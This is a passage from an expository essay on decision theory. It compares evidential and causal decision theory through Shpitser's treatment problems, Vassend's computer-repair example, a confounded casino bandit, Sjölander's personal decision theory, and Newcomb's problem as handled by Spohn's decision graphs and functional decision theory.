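On LessWrong, Shpitser had already rejected this kind of defense of EDT. He wrote that a theory that handles confounders properly no longer uses the expected death rate given HAART, and that if people still call it EDT, then "EDT can mean whatever you want it to mean". In his view, EDT cannot use concepts such as "confounder" or "causal effect".

His opponents answered that EDT applies only once the agent has P(outcome | act), and that how she finds it is not a question for decision theory. One of them compared finding it to noticing that her shoelaces are undone. She learns that by looking at her feet, and decision theory applies only when she considers whether to tie them.

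Another participant suggested that the two sides differed on whether a decision theory chooses an act from a description of a problem or from a finished model. He pointed out that most of the work in practical decision analysis goes into building the model, and that getting from the model to a decision is simple arithmetic. He therefore proposed combining each theory with the standard method for producing the model it needs, which is conditioning on the acts in the data for EDT and the methods in Pearl's textbook for CDT. EDT then fails the treatment problems and CDT solves them. He argued that repairing EDT's standard method by hand only leads back to Shpitser's dilemma.

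If decision theories take a finished model as input, the test of causal inference-completeness applies to neither CDT nor EDT. An agent who already has P(outcome | do(a)) for every act only has to multiply and add, and the ID algorithm is no more part of CDT than Bayes' rule is part of EDT. If the theories take a problem description instead, the result depends on which methods and information they are allowed. Shpitser said he had specified everything both theories needed, with a causal graph for CDT and the joint distribution of the recorded variables for EDT, but this gives CDT more information. An evidentialist who also receives the graph can use it as evidence about her patient, and with Lattimore and Rohde's method she gets all of Shpitser's treatment problems right.

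An evidentialist can use the same notation and rules of probability as a causal decision theorist and still recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Dawid considers it reasonable in most cases to assume that anything settled before the decision has the same distribution in every regime. In Newcomb's problem, this assumption covers the contents of the opaque box, so it favours taking both boxes. An evidentialist who trusts the predictor would reject the assumption there.

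### Vassend's reasons for holding EDT to its inferences

Vassend rejects the view that EDT can leave the choice of probabilities to others. He gives three reasons:

- If defenders of EDT may justify their probabilities in any way they like, the difference from CDT disappears. A smoker could simply stipulate that her P(cancer | smoke) equals P(cancer | do(smoke)).
- Agents often have no precise probabilities and cannot calculate expected utilities. They decide by inference from what they do know, so a theory of rational choice should be able to represent such inferences.
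- A complete theory should capture why one act is better than another, as well as which act is better.

He then describes an inference that he thinks EDT cannot represent. Suppose you have a computer that works well but occasionally freezes, you know nothing about repairs, and there is no repair shop nearby. You should leave it alone, for two reasons:

- *Claim 1:* Leaving the computer alone will not change the probability that it works.
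- *Claim 2:* Trying to repair it will lower that probability.

His formal version has a cause U, a component X that U influences, and an outcome E that depends on both. For example, U could be a hidden setting and X a dial that normally follows it, in a machine that works only when the two match. Suppose U is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and the dial matches it 90% of the time, so the machine works 90% of the time. The agent can force the dial to 1, force it to 2, or go to the cinema. Forcing the dial breaks its connection to U, so the two will match only half the time, and CDT correctly gives a 0.5 probability that the machine works for each way of forcing it. Going to the cinema leaves the graph and its probabilities unchanged, so CDT correctly gives 0.9 for that option.

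In EDT, Vassend formalises Claim 1 as P(works | cinema) = P(works), and Claim 2 as P(works | force) < P(works) for either way of forcing the dial. But the unconditional probability is an average over the acts:

P(works) = Σ P(works | act) · P(act).

If the agent has a 10% chance of forcing the dial, this is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. The cinema now raises the probability from 0.86 to 0.9, which contradicts Claim 1. A weighted average cannot equal its largest value when a smaller value has any weight. Conditioning on confounders does not remove the contradiction, because the agent's choice has none here.

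Vassend does not want to assume that agents assign probabilities to their own acts. He requires only that some assignment would be consistent with their other beliefs. His proof needs slightly more, because an assignment that gives the cinema a probability of one makes both claims true. The contradiction arises only if forcing the dial has a nonzero probability. This exception helps EDT very little, since an agent who is still deliberating is usually not certain what she will do.

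### Three replies to Vassend

One reply adds the act to the graph, with an arrow to X. The agent then has a new distribution Q, in which the machine works with probability 0.9 given the cinema and 0.5 given either way of forcing the dial. EDT therefore recommends the cinema. Vassend objects that this reply uses two distributions, P for the undisturbed machine and Q for the machine together with the agent, and that only causal reasoning would motivate keeping both.

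Lattimore and Rohde's approach suggests a way to use only one. Its model covers both the machine's past behaviour and its behaviour next week. Claim 1 then means that the machine will work next week as often as it did in the past if the agent leaves it alone, and Claim 2 means that it will work less often if she forces the dial. These are consistent even if she is undecided, because the past rate is not an average over her present options. Vassend challenged defenders of EDT to find a consistent way of expressing both claims, and this appears to be one. It still requires her to know that a forced dial no longer follows U, while everything else about the machine stays the same.

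Another reply is to give up Claim 1 and accept that leaving the computer alone raises the probability that it works. Vassend thinks this has a real drawback, because an evidentialist cannot then simply adopt a past frequency as her probability. Her probability also depends on how likely she is to interfere. Suppose the computer has malfunctioned about once every three weeks, so that 2/3 seems the natural probability that it works next week. If she thinks there is one chance in four that she will try a repair, and that this would reduce the probability to 1/3, her overall probability is 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 1/3, or about 0.58.

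0.58 is the better forecast, although Vassend finds it strange that an agent must consider her own future acts before she can assign a probability to anything she might influence. A friend who knew that she might open up the computer would also be less than 2/3 confident that it would work. She can still use the past frequency as the probability that it works if she leaves it alone, which is the figure she needs for her decision.

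The last reply is that EDT is only a theory of which acts are rational, so it need not imply that either claim is true or false. Vassend answers with the three reasons above, and adds that EDT commits agents to seeing their own acts as entangled with outside events. His worry about precise probabilities is easily answered in this example, because to choose the cinema, the agent only has to judge that the machine is more likely to work if she leaves it alone than if she forces the dial. She doesn't need exact figures or a comparison with the unconditional probability.

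His worry about stipulation is more serious, but a defender of EDT can answer it by requiring that the probabilities be the agent's actual degrees of belief, given all her evidence. In the earlier example, a lesion weakens the smoker's resolve in a way she cannot feel. If she believes that choosing to smoke is a sign of the lesion, she is not allowed to stipulate otherwise, even though doing so would give her CDT's answer.

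The demand for the right reasons is the hardest to satisfy. The evidentialist can say that going to the cinema is best because the machine is then most likely to work. If asked why forcing the dial makes failure more likely, she has to say that a forced dial no longer follows the hidden setting. She can express this by saying that U and X are independent when someone forces the dial, but most people would call it a fact about causes.

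## How causal decision theory and its successors fare on the same test

Causal decision theorists, like evidentialists, need causal knowledge from outside the records. A causal decision theorist who has only the hospital's table cannot reach a decision, because both graphs fit the table and nothing in CDT determines which one is true. How well CDT does on Shpitser's test depends on the version of the theory.

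The classical versions of causal decision theory have no method for finding effects. Gibbard and Harper's version uses the probabilities of conditionals such as "if I treated her, she would live". Skyrms's version uses a list of states outside the agent's influence. To apply it in the hospital, the doctor must already know whether condition C belongs on that list, which is what distinguishes the two graphs.

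Lewis's version averages over dependency hypotheses, each of which fully specifies how everything the agent cares about depends on her acts. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, agrees with the philosopher James Joyce that people cannot hold such detailed hypotheses in mind. Lewis suggested using ordinary conditionals instead, each covering many full hypotheses. Stern repeats Ellery Eells's objection that this may give the right answer for the wrong reason. The smoker should ignore the lesion because she cannot influence it, and she can see this without a theory of what "would" means.

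Classical CDT is therefore no closer to being causal inference-complete than EDT. Shpitser's charge that a successful evidentialist would be reinventing CDT makes sense only if "CDT" means the later, interventionist version.

### What the interventionist version adds

Interventionist CDT scores acts by P(outcome | do(a)), and the ID algorithm computes this whenever the graph and the data determine it. With the correct graph, interventionist CDT solves all four treatment problems.

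Meek and Glymour expressed the idea without a do-operator by adding a variable I for the agent's intervention and conditioning on its value. In the smoking lesion problem, the graph becomes L → S ← I, with L → C. Two arrowheads meet at S, so I is independent of the lesion, and learning that someone intervened to make herself smoke gives the same probability of cancer as do(smoke). On this account, EDT and CDT differ only in the event the agent conditions on.

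Stern points out that the variable I also has a value for not intervening, which gives the agent a third option, letting her habits decide. With the earlier figures, 26% of people smoke when nobody intervenes, so this option scores 0.26 − 2.6 = −2.34. That is better than making herself abstain (−2.6) and worse than making herself smoke (−1.6).

### When the agent is unsure of the graph

Stern's main proposal is for agents who do not know which graph is true. He replaces Lewis's dependency hypotheses with pairs, each consisting of a causal graph and a set of chances that fits it. The score of an act is

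Σ C(K) · V(do(a), K),

where K ranges over the pairs, C(K) is the agent's confidence in a pair, and V(do(a), K) is the expected utility of setting the act to a if that pair is correct.

This is the reasoning behind the earlier advice that the hospital doctor should treat only if he is more than about 71% confident that C is a prior illness.

The chances in each pair are objective features of the world. If they were the agent's own degrees of belief, she would be assigning probabilities to her own probabilities, even though she may be certain what she believes. Stern also requires each graph to include every common cause of two or more of its variables, so in the front-door problem the graph must contain the hidden trait, even though nobody recorded it. The g-formula then gives the effects under each hypothesis, so the agent does not need the ID algorithm.

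This is close to Lattimore and Rohde's Bayesian method, and its answers depend on the agent's prior in the same way when an effect is not identifiable.

Stern deliberately leaves open which graphs an agent should take seriously. In practice, choosing them is a large part of the problem, since three variables allow 25 graphs and ten allow more than four quintillion. An agent has to narrow them down using the order of events and her general knowledge, and an evidentialist can use the same information.

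### A casino where the average effects are useless

Even an agent who knows every P(outcome | do(a)) can choose badly. In *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015) show this with an imaginary casino that has two kinds of slot machine. The managers have found that a gambler's choice of machine depends on whether he is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking, and they adjust the payouts accordingly. Half the gamblers are drunk, and the lights blink half the time, independently of who is playing.

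| Gambler | Lights | Inclined to play | Win rate on machine 1 | Win rate on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Not blinking | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | Machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | Not blinking | Machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine. The law requires a win rate of at least 30%, so inspectors run a randomised trial. They find a win rate of 30% on each machine, because the four figures in each column average 30%.

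Neither the records nor the trial shows a difference between the machines, so an agent who compares P(win | machine) or P(win | do(machine)) will be indifferent. But a gambler who notices which machine he is about to play, and then plays the other one, wins 45% of the time. Knowing about the lights and how drunk he is would not help him further, because the better machine in every row is the one he is not inclined to play.

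He could work out the 45% without seeing the payout table. Half the people in the trial were inclined towards machine 1, and the casino's records show that such people win 15% of the time on it. If r is the win rate on machine 1 of those inclined towards machine 2, then

0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × r = 0.30,

so r = 0.45. With three machines, each equation of this kind would have two unknowns. Someone would have to run a new trial that recorded each gambler's inclination before assigning him a machine.

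The 45% is the probability of winning on one machine among people who would have chosen the other. It is a counterfactual, the third layer of the causal hierarchy, because it combines what people would have done with what somebody made them do. P(win | do(machine)) averages over everyone and loses this information. One can recover it by adding a variable i for the gambler's inclination, separate from his act, and then choose the act a with the highest P(win | do(a), i).

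The inclination resembles the "tickle" in the tickle defence, since the agent can notice it before acting and it carries information about hidden causes. In the smoking lesion, noticing the craving brings EDT into agreement with CDT, whereas in the casino, noticing the inclination changes what CDT recommends. An evidentialist can also use the inclination, but the casino's records alone are not enough, because they include nobody who acted against his inclination.

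The example counts against equating CDT with comparing average effects, but a more careful causal decision theorist can handle it. Skyrms's formula uses the agent's own probabilities at the time of choice. A gambler who knows the payout table and feels drawn to machine 1 must be in the first or last row, and each is equally likely. The formula then gives him a 15% chance on machine 1 and a 45% chance on machine 2.

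### From the average person to the individual

The most recent formal treatment of these theories, Sjölander's *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), extends the same idea by representing each agent by the values of all the background factors that determine how she acts and how well she fares. Sjölander defines CDT as choosing the act that the agent believes would be best on average if everyone in her population did it. Under his alternative, personal decision theory, she should choose the act that she believes would be best for her.

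Suppose 60% of people would be happier if they smoked and 40% if they did not. If everyone followed CDT in this sense, everyone would smoke, and 40% would choose wrongly. If everyone followed personal decision theory, nobody would choose wrongly. Sjölander suspects that some earlier authors understood CDT in the personal sense, though he found no clear statement of it.

He judges a theory by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker got everyone to adopt it, for example through education. He proves that, by this measure, CDT does at least as well as any theory that prescribes the same act to everyone, and that personal decision theory does at least as well as any theory. Both proofs assume that a theory affects people's utility only through their acts, and that people have correct beliefs about the quantities their theory uses.

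For personal decision theory, the assumption of correct beliefs is extremely strong, because each agent must know exactly what would happen to her under each act. In the casino, a gambler would have to know whether each machine would pay out on his next play. He would then win between 45% and 60% of the time, depending on how often both machines would have paid. Even unlimited data on other gamblers would not generally give him this knowledge. Sjölander's theorems compare the choices people make once they have correct answers, whereas Shpitser's test is about how they get those answers.

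### Newcomb's problem and the missing kind of link

The difficulties so far come from missing information. In Newcomb's problem, the agent knows how the prediction was made and what the boxes may contain, but it is unclear how to draw the causal graph. Shpitser conceded that CDT fails here because it does not represent the situation properly. It has no way to express that decisions are linked when neither causes the other. He thought EDT did not represent such problems properly either, and in the exchange on *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* he advised "fix CDT, not EDT", which meant extending what causal graphs can express.

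The notation from the earlier sections can connect the act with the prediction in two ways, but neither is satisfactory. A two-headed arrow would represent a hidden common cause, such as the agent's character. But do(act) deletes every arrow pointing into the act, including this one, so CDT recommends taking both boxes. An arrow from the act to the prediction would survive the intervention and favour taking one box, but it would run backwards in time, because the prediction came before the act.

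A commenter on the ice cream essay suggested that the problem rules out the intervention. By assumption, the predictor has already accounted for everything the agent might consider, so she cannot separate her act from its usual causes. If this is right, P(outcome | do(act)) does not describe any choice she could make.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a related difficulty for Stern in *IDT again*. Lewis would consider two hypotheses, that the opaque box is full and that it is empty. Taking both boxes pays £1,000 more under each, so it is the better act. But Stern's hypotheses must be causal graphs with chances attached. If the chance that the box is empty is 1, it does not vary with the prediction, so the arrow from the prediction to the box represents no dependence. Minimality, a standard condition on causal models, forbids such arrows.

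The agent would then need a single hypothesis that includes the predictor's success rate. Under that hypothesis, taking both boxes is best only if her decision is independent of the prediction. She can hardly believe that it is when she expects the predictor to have foreseen whatever she decides. Schwarz concludes that Stern's theory would recommend acting on a merely evidential correlation, which it was supposed to avoid. He considers relaxing the usual assumptions about causal models, but doing so would build causal relations into the conditional probabilities and make interventions unnecessary.

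### Spohn's decision graphs

One way to keep the link is to intervene on something earlier than the act. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, does this in order to defend one-boxing within CDT, after supporting two-boxing since 1976. His decision graphs are ordinary causal graphs in which no arrow leads into the act. For Newcomb's problem, the usual decision graph is

act → money ← prediction,

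and it favours taking both boxes.

Spohn says that this graph omits the decision itself, by which he means the whole state of beliefs, desires and intentions that produces the act. He calls a graph that includes it a reflexive decision graph. If the agent was already committed to a choice before the prediction, the decision is a common cause:

act ← decision → prediction.

Every arrow in the graph is causal and points forward in time. If the prediction matches the decision 95% of the time, the scores computed from do(decision) are the same as EDT's and favour taking one box. If we leave the decision out of the graph again, an arrow seems to run backwards from the act to the prediction. Spohn thinks this arrow appears only because the act and the prediction have a common cause.

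Spohn finds the idea easier to accept in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if a brain scan at midnight shows that you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours, and you keep the money whether or not you drink it. At noon you will have no reason to drink, so it seems that you cannot form the intention. Spohn answers that if you really decide before midnight, your decision causes both the scan result and the drinking. In his view, the best decision is to drink, and being decided includes refusing to reconsider at noon.

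Spohn does not accept evidential reasoning in general. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he recommends smoking. He advises against it only in a variant where the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking, because a rational person would then avoid having the desire.

The Newcomb case depends on a less plausible assumption. People usually first hear about the boxes when standing in front of them, after the prediction has been made. Spohn replies that an agent may have been committed to one-boxing all along without having thought about it, just as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa before anyone asks. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

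Eells had drawn a different graph, in which an unknown factor X causes both the decision and the prediction, and the decision does not affect the prediction. On this graph, two-boxing is best. Records of past players' decisions and predictions could fit either graph, so this part of Newcomb's problem resembles the two-hospital problem. To tell the graphs apart, researchers would have to change some people's decisions before the prediction and see whether the predictions changed.

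### Nodes for the output of a computation

Timeless decision theory, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2010, avoids the need for an early commitment. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out its successor, functional decision theory, in 2017. Both theories treat a decision as the output of a computation, and the same computation can run more than once. Two calculators of the same model show the same answer to the same sum, although neither causes the other's answer. Similarly, a predictor who works out where the agent's reasoning will lead is running the computation that the agent will later run.

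The graph gets a node F for the computation's output, with arrows to the agent's act and to the prediction. Functional decision theory scores an option by

Σ P(outcome | do(F = a)) · U(outcome).

In Newcomb's problem, this calculation has the same form as Spohn's and favours taking one box. In the smoking lesion, do(F = smoke) leaves the lesion unchanged, so the theory recommends smoking, as CDT does. It also agrees with CDT on the four treatment problems, since nothing about the new patient depends on a run of her doctor's reasoning.

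Unlike in Spohn's account, F is not an event at a particular time. The agent need not have made up her mind before the prediction, because a computation's output does not depend on when someone runs it. But this means the arrows out of F are no longer causal in the ordinary sense.

### Whether the completeness proof still applies

The ID algorithm applies directly to Spohn's graphs because every arrow in them is causal. It can compute the effect of setting the decision as easily as the effect of setting the act. However, it cannot determine which of the two the agent controls, and the recommendation in Newcomb's problem depends on this.

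We can also run the algorithm on the graphs of functional decision theory if we treat F as one more variable, but with weaker guarantees.

The algorithm relies on modularity, the assumption that an intervention leaves the other factors unchanged. If a computation outputs "one box", supposing that it outputs "two boxes" is like supposing that 7 × 8 is 54. It is unclear what else would have to change. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no full theory of such suppositions.

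Identification from data also requires records of every value of the variable. A deterministic computation always gives the same output for the same input, so no record can contain both outputs for that input. The agent can learn how often the predictor has been right about other people, but she must assume that the same link between output and prediction holds for her.

The proof of completeness also allows any relationship between variables that the graph permits. In Newcomb's problem one may want to assume more, such as that the predictor always runs the computation correctly. The prediction under do(F = a) is then a, even if a hidden cause also connects F with the prediction, in which case the ID algorithm would report failure. A complete procedure for these graphs would need rules for such exact links, and neither Spohn's account nor functional decision theory comes with a proof that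 it has them.

Finally, somebody has to decide which arrows belong in the graph. If the predictor uses a rough psychological sketch of the agent instead of a perfect simulation, it is hard to say whether the sketch runs the same computation as the agent. A randomised trial can settle whether an arrow belongs in the graph for ordinary causes, but nobody has a comparable test for whether two physical processes share a computation.

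### Measuring the link between a theory and a prediction

Sjölander's treatment of Newcomb's problem avoids some of these difficulties. He adds a variable D for the decision theory a person follows and notes that it resembles the node in functional decision theory. Unlike the output of a fixed computation, D varies from person to person, and a teacher could change it.

In his graph, D influences both the act and the prediction. A set of background traits G, such as age and education, may influence all three. If x is the small sum and z the large one, the payoff is x for taking both boxes plus z if the predictor expected one-boxing. Let Δ be the amount by which switching everyone from EDT to CDT would raise the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. Then a population of CDT agents does better on average than a population of EDT agents if

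Δ < x / z,

and worse if Δ is larger. This assumes that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing.

With prizes of £1,000 and £1,000,000, the threshold is 0.001. If Δ is 0.9, perhaps because the predictor can read people's reasoning from their brain activity, EDT earns £899,000 more than CDT on average. If Δ is zero, CDT earns £1,000 more. Personal decision theory also recommends taking both boxes, so it does as well as CDT if the predictor treats the two kinds of agent alike. Sjölander's optimality proof does not cover this case, because here a person's theory affects her payoff through the prediction as well as through her act.

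An agent who almost always takes one box may do very slightly better than one who always does so. Suppose that when the agent takes both boxes with probability p, the predictor expects two-boxing with probability p². The best value of p is then 0.0005, which beats certain one-boxing by 25 pence on average.

The predictor's accuracy does not determine Δ. Suppose half the population has studied philosophy. Of these, 90% follow CDT and 10% follow EDT. Among everyone else, the proportions are reversed. A predictor who looks only at people's education and expects only philosophers to take both boxes will be right 90% of the time. EDT agents will receive £900,000 on average and CDT agents £101,000. But Δ is zero, because changing someone's decision theory does not change their education. If everyone followed EDT, the average payoff would be £500,000, and if everyone followed CDT, it would be £501,000.

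A commenter on the ice cream essay made a similar point: the agent should take one box if the predictor observes her reasoning, and both if the prediction is independent of it. The choice depends on how likely the first case is compared with the second. With the usual payoffs, one-boxing is better if the first case has more than a one in a thousand chance.

An evidentialist can object that Sjölander's standard is already causal, since it asks what would happen if a policy-maker changed everyone's theory. In the philosophy example, people who follow EDT really are richer. But the objection does not help the evidentialist much here. If she knows her own education and how the predictor works, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction, so EDT would also recommend taking both boxes.

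Estimating Δ is an ordinary problem of causal inference. G influences both a person's decision theory and the prediction, so the graph for these variables has the same shape as the one in Shpitser's second treatment problem. If the records include G, researchers can compare people with the same traits and average over the population, which gives zero in the example. Otherwise, Δ is not identifiable from the records, and researchers would have to teach decision theories to people chosen at random before the predictor studied them.
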